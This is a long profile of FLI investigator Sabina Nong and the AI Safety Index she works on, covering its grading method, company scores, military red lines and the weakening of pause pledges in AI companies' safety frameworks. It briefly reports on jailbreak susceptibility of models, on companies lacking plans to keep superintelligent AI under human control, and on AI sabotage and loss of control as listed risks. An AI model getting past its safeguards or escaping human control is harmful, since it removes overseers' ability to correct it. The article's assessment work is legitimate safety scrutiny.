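# Sabina Nong, AI safety investigator at the Future of Life Institute

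## Education, early research and the first editions of the AI Safety Index

Sabina Nong is an AI safety investigator at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. According to her FLI staff biography, she leads investigations into the safety practices of leading general-purpose AI companies, whose models can take on a wide range of tasks. The findings go into the AI Safety Index (the Index), FLI's twice-yearly report card on those companies.

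The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicly opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, and says that companies now develop the most advanced systems in an unsafe and unaccountable way. It also campaigns on that position. FLI has reported in its newsletter on the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering it held in Washington, and on a brief it filed in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. FLI is therefore not a neutral party, and readers of the Index may fairly wonder how much its campaigning influences the grades. As a safeguard, FLI has a panel of outside experts assign the grades, and Nong works on the evidence that the panel reads.

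### Information campaigns and election integrity

Nong has a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in international policy from Stanford, where she specialised in cyber policy. Before working on AI policy, she researched election integrity and information campaigns, which are organised efforts to spread a message or a falsehood through many accounts or outlets at once. She did this work at Berkeley's Human Rights Investigations Lab and at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

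Both labs practise open-source investigation, which establishes facts from publicly available material such as social media posts, videos and public records. Investigators collect the material and then verify it, for instance by working out where and when someone filmed a video. They also document where each item came from, so that an editor or a court can retrace their steps. Alexa Koenig, who co-founded the Berkeley lab, directed the development of international standards for this work, the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations. The protocol came out in December 2020 in partnership with the UN Human Rights Office, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Advisory Council*.

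The DFRLab, which began at the Atlantic Council in 2016, focuses on influence operations and other digital threats and has carried out more than 1,000 investigations. One case study on its site covers Spamouflage, a China-linked network that targeted the elections of the Tibetan parliament-in-exile. The lab found that the network was growing more sophisticated but had limited reach. During the 2024 US election, the lab tracked more than 75 cases of foreign interference, according to the Atlantic Council's *A look back at 2024*.

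FLI's biography does not connect Nong with any particular case. It lists her work in order but without dates, and does not explain why she moved into AI policy.

### AI governance at Stanford

Nong studied AI governance at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, in the context of geopolitical competition and differences in how countries regulate AI. Her master's programme required a practical project for an outside partner. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *MIP's 2025 Capstone Projects Tackle Global Challenges* lists her in the 2025 cohort, on a team with Sandeep Abraham, Kevin Klyman and Emily Capstick. The four worked with Digital Futures Lab, a nonprofit research network in India, on open-source AI, meaning models that developers release for others to use and adapt.

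The team first assumed that a shortage of affordable computing power was the biggest barrier to AI adoption in India. Abraham and Klyman went to Bengaluru to ask developers, entrepreneurs, researchers and educators about this. The team explained in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Globe Trotting MIP Students Aim for Policy Impact* that the answers complicated this assumption, because Indian developers had already found ways around the shortage, such as using smaller or more efficient systems. Interviewees also saw open-source AI as a way to reduce poverty and were optimistic about India's future in the field.

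*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a longer piece of research at HAI, followed. It examines the Chinese companies that release open-weight models. These companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Stanford HAI published the brief on 16 December 2025 with DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Nong is the second of five authors, with Caroline Meinhardt, Graham Webster, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning. They do not specify who wrote which part, so the conclusions belong to all five. The author note describes Nong as an AI governance researcher and HAI research assistant and does not mention FLI.

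The brief's main finding is that Chinese developers had caught up with American ones in open models and, by some measures, passed them. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new models on the site that were adapted from an existing model were based on a Chinese one. In early December, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare models' answers.

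Meinhardt and colleagues treat these numbers with caution because nobody has a full count of how people use a model after downloading it, developers can game leaderboards, and many benchmark results come from the developers themselves. They therefore close by recommending that governments find out how people deploy the models before basing policy on download counts.

The authors also link American policy to Chinese engineering. The US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. Many Chinese developers have since adopted a "mixture of experts" design, which needs less computing power because only part of the model works on each piece of text. Kimi K2, from the startup Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them at a time. Chinese government support for open models also mattered, though the authors found that it mostly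 consisted of favourable conditions and saw no guarantee that it would last. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted in August 2026 that the releases had continued.

A small part of the brief covers safety, the subject closest to Nong's present job. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking than comparable American ones. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, usually with a specially written prompt. Chinese models spread across the world, so weak safety practice in China becomes a problem elsewhere, and outsiders who want to reduce the risk will probably have to deal with the labs and their regulators. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore suggest selective engagement, rather than the United States shunning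 Chinese labs, on subjects such as incident reporting, where the parties can cooperate without giving away sensitive technical knowledge.

One table compares four Chinese model families, including what each developer had disclosed. DeepSeek had published a peer-reviewed report with 12 pages on safety, and Moonshot a technical report with a section on safety evaluations. For Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), the table mentions reports on benchmark performance but nothing on safety. The Index makes a similar comparison across more companies and many more practices.

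### The 2024 and Summer 2025 editions

The Index was a year old when the brief appeared. FLI had published the first edition in December 2024 and the second in July 2025. FLI's web page for the 2024 edition names the reviewers and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, but not Nong. The opening pages and summary of the Summer 2025 report name the reviewers but no staff. These sources don't show that she worked on either edition. FLI gathered the evidence for the second between 24 March and 24 June 2025, around the time her class at Stanford was finishing its degree.

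For the first edition, seven reviewers assessed six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), they used 42 indicators grouped into six domains. Each indicator is a specific practice or result on which FLI collects evidence for every company. Grades follow the American university scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. FLI recruited the reviewers mainly from universities to reduce conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

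According to press headlines that FLI collected, the highest grade was a C and Meta received an F. The reviewers judged that no company had an adequate strategy for keeping AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence safe and under human control. All the flagship models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. The reviewers also thought that companies without independent oversight could not resist the commercial incentive to cut corners, and they called for third parties to check the companies' risk assessments.

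Russell made the more basic objection that none of the companies' safety work provides a quantitative guarantee of safety. He said such a guarantee may be impossible for opaque systems trained on vast amounts of data. If he is right, a high grade on the Index would be evidence that a company acts responsibly, but even a company that adopted every practice the Index rewards could be unable to show that its models are safe.

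For the Summer 2025 edition, FLI added DeepSeek and reduced the number of indicators to 33. Five of the original reviewers returned, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT joined them, and Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did not take part. Because the panel and indicators changed, a company's rise or fall between the two editions is weak evidence by itself that its conduct changed. The table gives the overall results from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with the grades in two of the six domains.

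| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.64 | C+ | D |
| OpenAI | C | 2.10 | C | F |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 1.76 | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | 1.23 | F | F |
| Meta | D | 1.06 | D | F |
| Zhipu AI | F | 0.62 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.37 | F | F |

Some of the overall letter grades were close calls. Anthropic scored 2.64, just short of the 2.7 that a B- is worth on the usual American scale. Its lead came partly from risk assessment, where it was the only company to have run trials with human participants on whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. OpenAI came second partly because it was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company.

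No company scored above a D in Existential Safety, the domain that covers companies' plans for keeping AI that matches or exceeds human ability under human control. FLI contrasted these grades with the companies' own expectation that they would build such systems within the decade.

The panel had doubts even about the better performers' testing. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. One reviewer criticized these companies for usually failing to explain how a test related to the risk in question, and had very low confidence that they would detect a dangerous capability in time.

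FLI added a caution about the two Chinese companies' grades, because the Index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom had passed no comparable rules, so Chinese firms had less need to govern themselves. This regulatory divergence, one of the subjects of Nong's research at Stanford, is a good reason not to read the two failing grades as a straightforward measure of danger. However, FLI also urged DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release, which is a weakness in the model itself regardless of national norms.

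Most of FLI's advice was specific to each company, and FLI considered it fairly easy to follow. Google DeepMind, for example, could publish results from testing its models without safeguards, which would show more accurately what the models can do. FLI also recommended that all seven companies publish a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling the human-level or superhuman AI they intend to build.

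## The Winter 2025 edition: how the evidence was gathered and graded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the third edition of the Index at the start of December 2025. It is the earliest edition that FLI's pages connect with Nong. The edition's web page includes a short video in which she and Max Tegmark discuss a "race to the top" on safety among AI companies. She gave interviews about the results to NBC News and Scripps News.

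The report has no byline. Its opening pages and methodology name the eight outside reviewers, who assigned the grades, but no FLI staff, so readers cannot tell which evidence Nong gathered or which passages she wrote.

### Collecting the evidence

FLI used 35 indicators in six domains for this edition, keeping most of them from the Summer 2025 edition so that readers could compare the two. Two robustness tests could not be repeated on newer models, so FLI replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, covering the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and FLI's own October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability).

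FLI chose the companies by starting with the ten highest-ranked models on the LMArena leaderboard on 8 October 2025. That produced seven companies, including Alibaba Cloud, a newcomer. Meta no longer had a model at that level, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in superintelligence research.

Most of the evidence came from public documents dated up to 8 November 2025. The sources that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists are model cards (developers' descriptions of a model's abilities and test results), research papers, company policies, benchmark results and interviews with executives. FLI preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. It also built on other groups' research. For example, the indicators on safety frameworks came from SaferAI, a nonprofit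 that rates companies' risk management.

Some of this evidence was out of date by the time FLI published it. The reviewers considered GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, but OpenAI and Google had since released GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

To fill gaps in the public record, FLI emailed the companies a 34-question survey on 13 October and gave them until the end of the month to reply. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing. The others covered outside testing before a model's release, the companies' internal use of their models, and their safety teams and frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Companies could skip any question, and FLI published the answers in full.

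FLI then sorted everything into grading sheets and sent them, with the survey answers, to the review panel on 10 November. The eight reviewers volunteered their time, according to the two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). They had until 20 November to finish. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company a letter from A+ to F. The sheets described each letter in absolute terms, so a company's grade did not depend on how its competitors performed.

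FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each reviewer could decide which mattered most. At least three reviewers had to grade each domain. FLI averaged their grades into a domain score, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. It keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

### Whistleblowing policy, from evidence to grade

Three of the four indicators in the Governance & Accountability domain concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns.

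FLI scored the quality of each policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Most items came from international standards, such as the EU's whistleblowing directive. FLI added others specific to AI, such as whether the policy protects an employee who reports that the company has broken its own safety framework. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7. Meta followed with 2.2, xAI with 1.0 and Alibaba Cloud with 0.5, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

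The order of the top three means little because it depends on how the items are weighted. The published averages match those produced by dividing the items into five groups and giving each group equal weight. A simple average of the 29 items would put OpenAI first with 5.2, ahead of Google with 5.1 and Anthropic with 5.0.

A zero can also be misleading, because FLI gave 0 points wherever it found no information. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, and FLI found no public policy, so it gave the company 0 on every item. Z.ai may have no policy, or a good one that it keeps private. All eight companies scored 0 for training staff on whistleblowing, which could mean that none offers thorough training or that none has described it.

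The sheets also contain at least one mistake. Google told FLI in the survey that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to its code of conduct. FLI wrote in the grading sheet that Google DeepMind had no public policy "according to the Company Survey". FLI may have been right not to count a general code of conduct as a full whistleblowing policy, but that was its own judgement, not Google's answer. The reviewers had both documents and could have noticed the difference.

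For the indicator on companies' actual conduct, FLI relied mainly on news reports. It cited a former Google Cloud director's lawsuit alleging retaliation, and Meta's attempt to hold a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to an agreement not to criticise the company. FLI returned to Meta's conduct in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), judging that it undermined a reasonable written policy.

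The reviewers considered all four indicators and gave Anthropic a B- for governance (2.82), OpenAI a C+ (2.54) and Google DeepMind a C- (1.80). Google DeepMind came third even though its whistleblowing policy scored highest. The reviewers also considered company structure, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which have to balance profit with a stated mission. The reviewers chose their own weights and FLI does not publish them, so outsiders can't work out how much the policy score affected the final grade.

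### The results

The overall scores are simple to check. Anthropic's six domain scores add up to 16.04:

(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) ÷ 6 = 2.67

Anthropic therefore received a C+, which starts at 2.3, and missed a B- by 0.03. Its score in Existential Safety lowered its average the most, and without that domain it would have scored 2.96. OpenAI also received a C+, scoring 0.01 above the minimum.

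| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 3.18 | 2.43 | 2.65 | 1.22 | 2.82 | 3.74 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 3.00 | 1.77 | 2.55 | 1.00 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.68 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 1.15 | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 1.18 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
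| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.74 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 1.54 |

Anthropic came first in every domain, but the Future of Life Institute noted two steps backwards. Anthropic's latest round of testing did not include a human uplift trial, a type of trial with human participants that had set the company apart in the previous edition. In August 2025 it also began training its models on customers' conversations by default.

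The reviewers doubted the independence of outside safety testing across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI restricted what outside testers could publish before a model's release, and Google DeepMind paid its testers. Z.ai was the only company that let testers publish without censorship, even though it ranked fifth overall.

As in the previous edition, no company scored above a D in Existential Safety, and the reviewers found no credible plans for keeping control of the AI that the companies were racing to build. They also thought some companies had set their thresholds for action too high. Anthropic, for instance, would introduce certain safeguards only once a model could automate the work of junior researchers. One reviewer considered this unrealistic if people are not good enough at drawing out what a model can do, because a model might then pass the threshold unnoticed.

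### Nong's reading of the results

Nong told NBC News that the companies fell into two clusters, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other five. The overall scores support this. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the leading three, was 0.91 points ahead of xAI, while the five companies in the lower group were within 0.19 points of each other.

The divide was less clear in some domains. In Current Harms, which measures how models perform on safety tests and how companies protect users, OpenAI scored 1.77 and DeepSeek 1.67. Google DeepMind was only slightly ahead of xAI in Information Sharing. The gap was much wider in Risk Assessment, where the three leaders had published far more about their testing.

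In an interview with Scripps News, Nong described the top tier as doing more "in a publicly transparent way" (Denver7, *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks*). This fits the evidence better than saying that these companies are safer, because the Index mostly measures what companies have disclosed.

She was blunter about superintelligence. In NBC News' *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, she said she did not think companies were prepared for the existential risk of the systems they were about to create. She told Scripps News that people might be creating something too powerful to monitor and control, and that she wanted "more concrete plans of control".

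The panel's grades support her point about the companies' lack of preparation. Her suggestion that companies are about to build superintelligence is a forecast, which the Index does not test. FLI starts from the companies' stated ambitions and asks whether their plans match. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, wants companies to go further and prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, which he compared with the requirement for nuclear reactors.

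### Chinese regulation

In the previous edition, FLI had cautioned about bias against Chinese companies. To reduce it, FLI gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. FLI separated binding laws from voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explained how each affects companies. For example, Chinese companies often follow voluntary standards because this helps them pass government assessments.

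The subject is close to Nong's research at Stanford, but FLI does not credit anyone by name for this part of the report.

The summaries helped Chinese companies in some areas. China requires AI companies to label generated content, both visibly and with hidden marks, and the reviewers commended the companies for this. But in risk assessment, FLI found no binding national rules on the most serious dangers of advanced AI. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk applications, but its regulation did not apply to any of the three Chinese companies, whose models came under Beijing or Zhejiang province.

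DeepSeek's overall score rose by 0.65 between the two editions and Z.ai's by 0.50, the largest increases of any company. The new summaries, changes in the indicators and changes in the companies' conduct may all have contributed. The panel also had two new members, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

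The summaries also introduce a bias, because a legal requirement is not evidence that a company complies with it. On incident reporting, FLI gave the reviewers the same description of Chinese law for all three companies. It added evidence of practice only for Z.ai, which had described its emergency procedures in the survey. The other two could therefore receive credit for a legal duty without any evidence that they had fulfilled it.

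### Disclosure and verification

FLI acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful. The Index differs in this way from the open-source investigations of Nong's early career, where verification is a basic step. An outsider can confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but usually not that its engineers follow it.

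FLI can still catch some contradictions. Z.ai said in the survey that it had published its safety framework, but FLI could not find one online and told the reviewers so. FLI had no similar way to check xAI's answer that most of the measures in xAI's framework were fully in operation.

The Index may therefore give a careful but secretive company a lower grade than a more open company with worse practices. The three companies that ignored the survey finished in the last three places. Not answering may have lowered their grades, but companies that neglect safety may also be less willing to answer questions about it. The grades alone cannot show which explanation is right, and FLI admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. FLI left out some important subjects, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose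 this.

The problem may be growing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), published a week after the Index, reported on a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

Secrecy is still a fair reason for a low grade when the question is whether the public has grounds to trust a company. The grades are weaker evidence of how dangerous a company's models are.

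### FLI as campaigner and assessor

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern FLI itself. They cover whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Z.ai's chief executive signed it. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

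Answering the survey at least gives the public more information. Signing the statement shows that a company's leaders agree with FLI about policy, but a company could have excellent safety practices and still oppose a ban.

The effect on the scores is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on both of these indicators would raise the domain score by 0.8 and the overall score by 0.13. That is far too little to explain the gap between the two clusters, but it could move Anthropic or OpenAI across a grade boundary, since both were so close to one. Reviewers were also free to ignore either indicator.

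FLI's campaigning is more obvious in how it presented the results. Its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reported the grades alongside the superintelligence statement and Tegmark's complaint that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". Tegmark also used an interview about the grades with Fortune (2025) to call for "an FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that approves medicines. FLI had been campaigning on the subject for years. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) mentioned FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models.

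The outside panel, again drawn mainly from universities, is FLI's main protection against bias. Its members could criticize the method on the grading sheets. FLI published the sheets, so a company that disputes its grade can point to the evidence it considers wrong or missing.

These safeguards are limited because FLI chooses the reviewers, decides what to measure and prepares the evidence they read. It also supplied its own scores for whistleblowing policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether any one reviewer's grades changed a result.

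In their public replies, OpenAI, Google and xAI did not engage with any of this or dispute a particular grade or piece of evidence. OpenAI told NBC News that safety was core to its work and that it tested its models rigorously, internally and with independent experts. Google pointed to its safety framework. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated message, according to a Reuters story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

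The NBC, Reuters, Scripps and Axios stories did not quote any outside critics of the method either. NBC disclosed that its reporter's fellowship came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from FLI, and said the centre had no say in the reporting. The following summer, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) came closest to a caution by noting that FLI had long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

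## The Summer 2026 edition and Nong's case against company self-governance

FLI published the fourth edition of the Index in July 2026, and Nong's part in it is easier to trace. The journalist Nihal Krishan (2026) wrote in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that she led the evidence-gathering and spoke to him from the launch in Seoul. The report again has no byline, but it lists her email address for suggestions about the method.

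In the interview, she went further than she had in December, arguing that AI companies' promises about their own conduct are not enough. Her reasons were the companies' limits on military use, their weakened pledges to pause, and their lack of a plan for controlling AI that improves itself.

### Changes to the method

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, up from eight companies and 35 indicators. FLI had decided to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and the new addition, Mistral, is the only European one. Meta answered the survey after ignoring the previous one, but xAI did not.

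Both new indicators belong to the Current Harms domain. One covers serious incidents involving a company's products and the company's response, and the other covers what a company supplies to armed forces and what limits it sets. FLI warned the reviewers that the military evidence varied in strength, from official contracts to press reports that the companies dispute.

In its survey, FLI now asked whether outside testers had financial or governance ties to the company or depended on it for business. It also summarised new American state laws for the reviewers, alongside the Chinese rules and the EU code of practice. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Six had served on the previous panel, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined them.

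### The results

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Overall grade | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | F | F |
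| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | F | F |

Seven of the eight returning companies scored lower than before, but the top three companies' scores hardly changed. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, but its grade fell from a C+ to a C because it had been just above the boundary. FLI still gives it a C+ in one passage of the report.

The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way. xAI's score fell most in Information Sharing, from 2.20 to a D, a drop of at least 0.9. xAI did not answer the survey, which may explain part of this drop. The reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research.

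Mistral objected to the Index's method, telling Axios that it penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

FLI's report is inconsistent about the highest grade for Existential Safety. The text gives it as a C-, which Krishan repeated, but the scorecard and the domain table both show a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. The D+ is more likely to be correct. Even that is a small improvement in the area Nong went on to criticize most seriously, since no company had scored above a D in the previous edition. OpenAI's score must have risen by about 0.3 or more.

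### Red lines and the Minab school strike

Companies' red lines are the uses of their AI that they refuse to allow. In Krishan's paraphrase, Nong objects that companies define these limits by the kind of use rather than the outcome. Her example was the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Reported death tolls range from about 120 children to as many as 180 people.

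According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the Washington Post suggested that Anthropic's model Claude may have played a part through Maven, a military targeting system. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

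Nong said, "Even if Claude actually made a mistake there, it's not against the red lines." She did not say that Claude had made a mistake, and FLI did not find that it had.

Her description of the red lines is accurate. Anthropic refuses to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit covers a strike that AI helps to plan and a person approves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but argued that such a use would not violate the red lines because a human made the final decision.

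Other companies' limits follow the same pattern or are looser. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Google says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it did not publicly seek firm guarantees. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said choices about deployment "are not our business".

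Limits on use do have a practical advantage, because a company can write them into a contract and turn a customer away before harm occurs. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use in February and lost the contract. The Pentagon then named it a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. This is good evidence that a company can keep a voluntary limit under heavy pressure.

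An outcome rule would be harder to apply, since a company may not learn what its customer did. But limits on use have the same problem. If Amodei could not find out how the military had used Claude, Anthropic would also struggle to tell if the military had crossed its existing red lines.

Companies do define unacceptable outcomes elsewhere. In a separate document, written to meet its legal duties, Anthropic counts more than 50 deaths in a single incident as large-scale harm. The reported toll at Minab is well above that. But the risks Anthropic lists there are cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. It does not list conventional targeting, so Nong's criticism still applies.

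The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but gave it a B- in Current Harms, up from a C+ in the previous edition and the best grade in the domain. The reviewers evidently gave more weight to other evidence, such as the company's strong results on safety benchmarks.

### The weakening of pause pledges

Nong told Krishan that Anthropic had once promised to stop development at a stated danger level whatever its competitors did, but would now only consider pausing if they did the same. She said OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". She concluded that corporate self-governance is "in itself inadequate" and predicted that companies would take back more of their promises.

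Anthropic made its pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. The original 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fall behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

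Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new policies. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but protection against state-backed theft of its models is now only a recommendation. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Nong left out the second condition.

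The old promise was also less firm than her account suggests. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore think the commitment was always conditional.

Many people understood it differently. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter on the post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If the commenter is right, employees were giving an assurance that the policy's text did not support.

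Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version, in an announcement that does not use the word "pause". First, Anthropic often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible".

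In return, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They still had doubts about the replacement, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and needs outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. It could also publicly report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still release a model.

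The evidence on the other three companies is thinner, because the Future of Life Institute attributes the criticism of all three to a single reviewer. That reviewer thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pledge, but said only that Meta had backslid, which is milder than Nong's wording.

The dates also make it less clear that the industry retreated together. OpenAI's framework, which lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change and before the previous edition of the Index. Meta and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks in April 2026, soon after Anthropic. Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that Meta or Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example.

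Nong is therefore right that the pledges have become weaker, although some were weak to begin with. Her prediction that companies will keep withdrawing promises is plausible, because the commercial pressure she blames remains.

### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic reasonably replies that if a careful company stops while others continue, a less careful one may take the lead. The company that stopped would also lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models, so a pause could leave the world in more danger than before.

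This assumes that the company is substantially safer than the competitors that would overtake it, and that its pause would have little effect on them or on governments. Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real but question the second assumption. They think a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might prompt others to act. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, since no leading company has tried pausing.

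Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different objection under the username So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He left open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because a competitor would do it less safely, but argued that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion about regulation, that Anthropic should campaign harder for common rules if nothing else can solve the problem.

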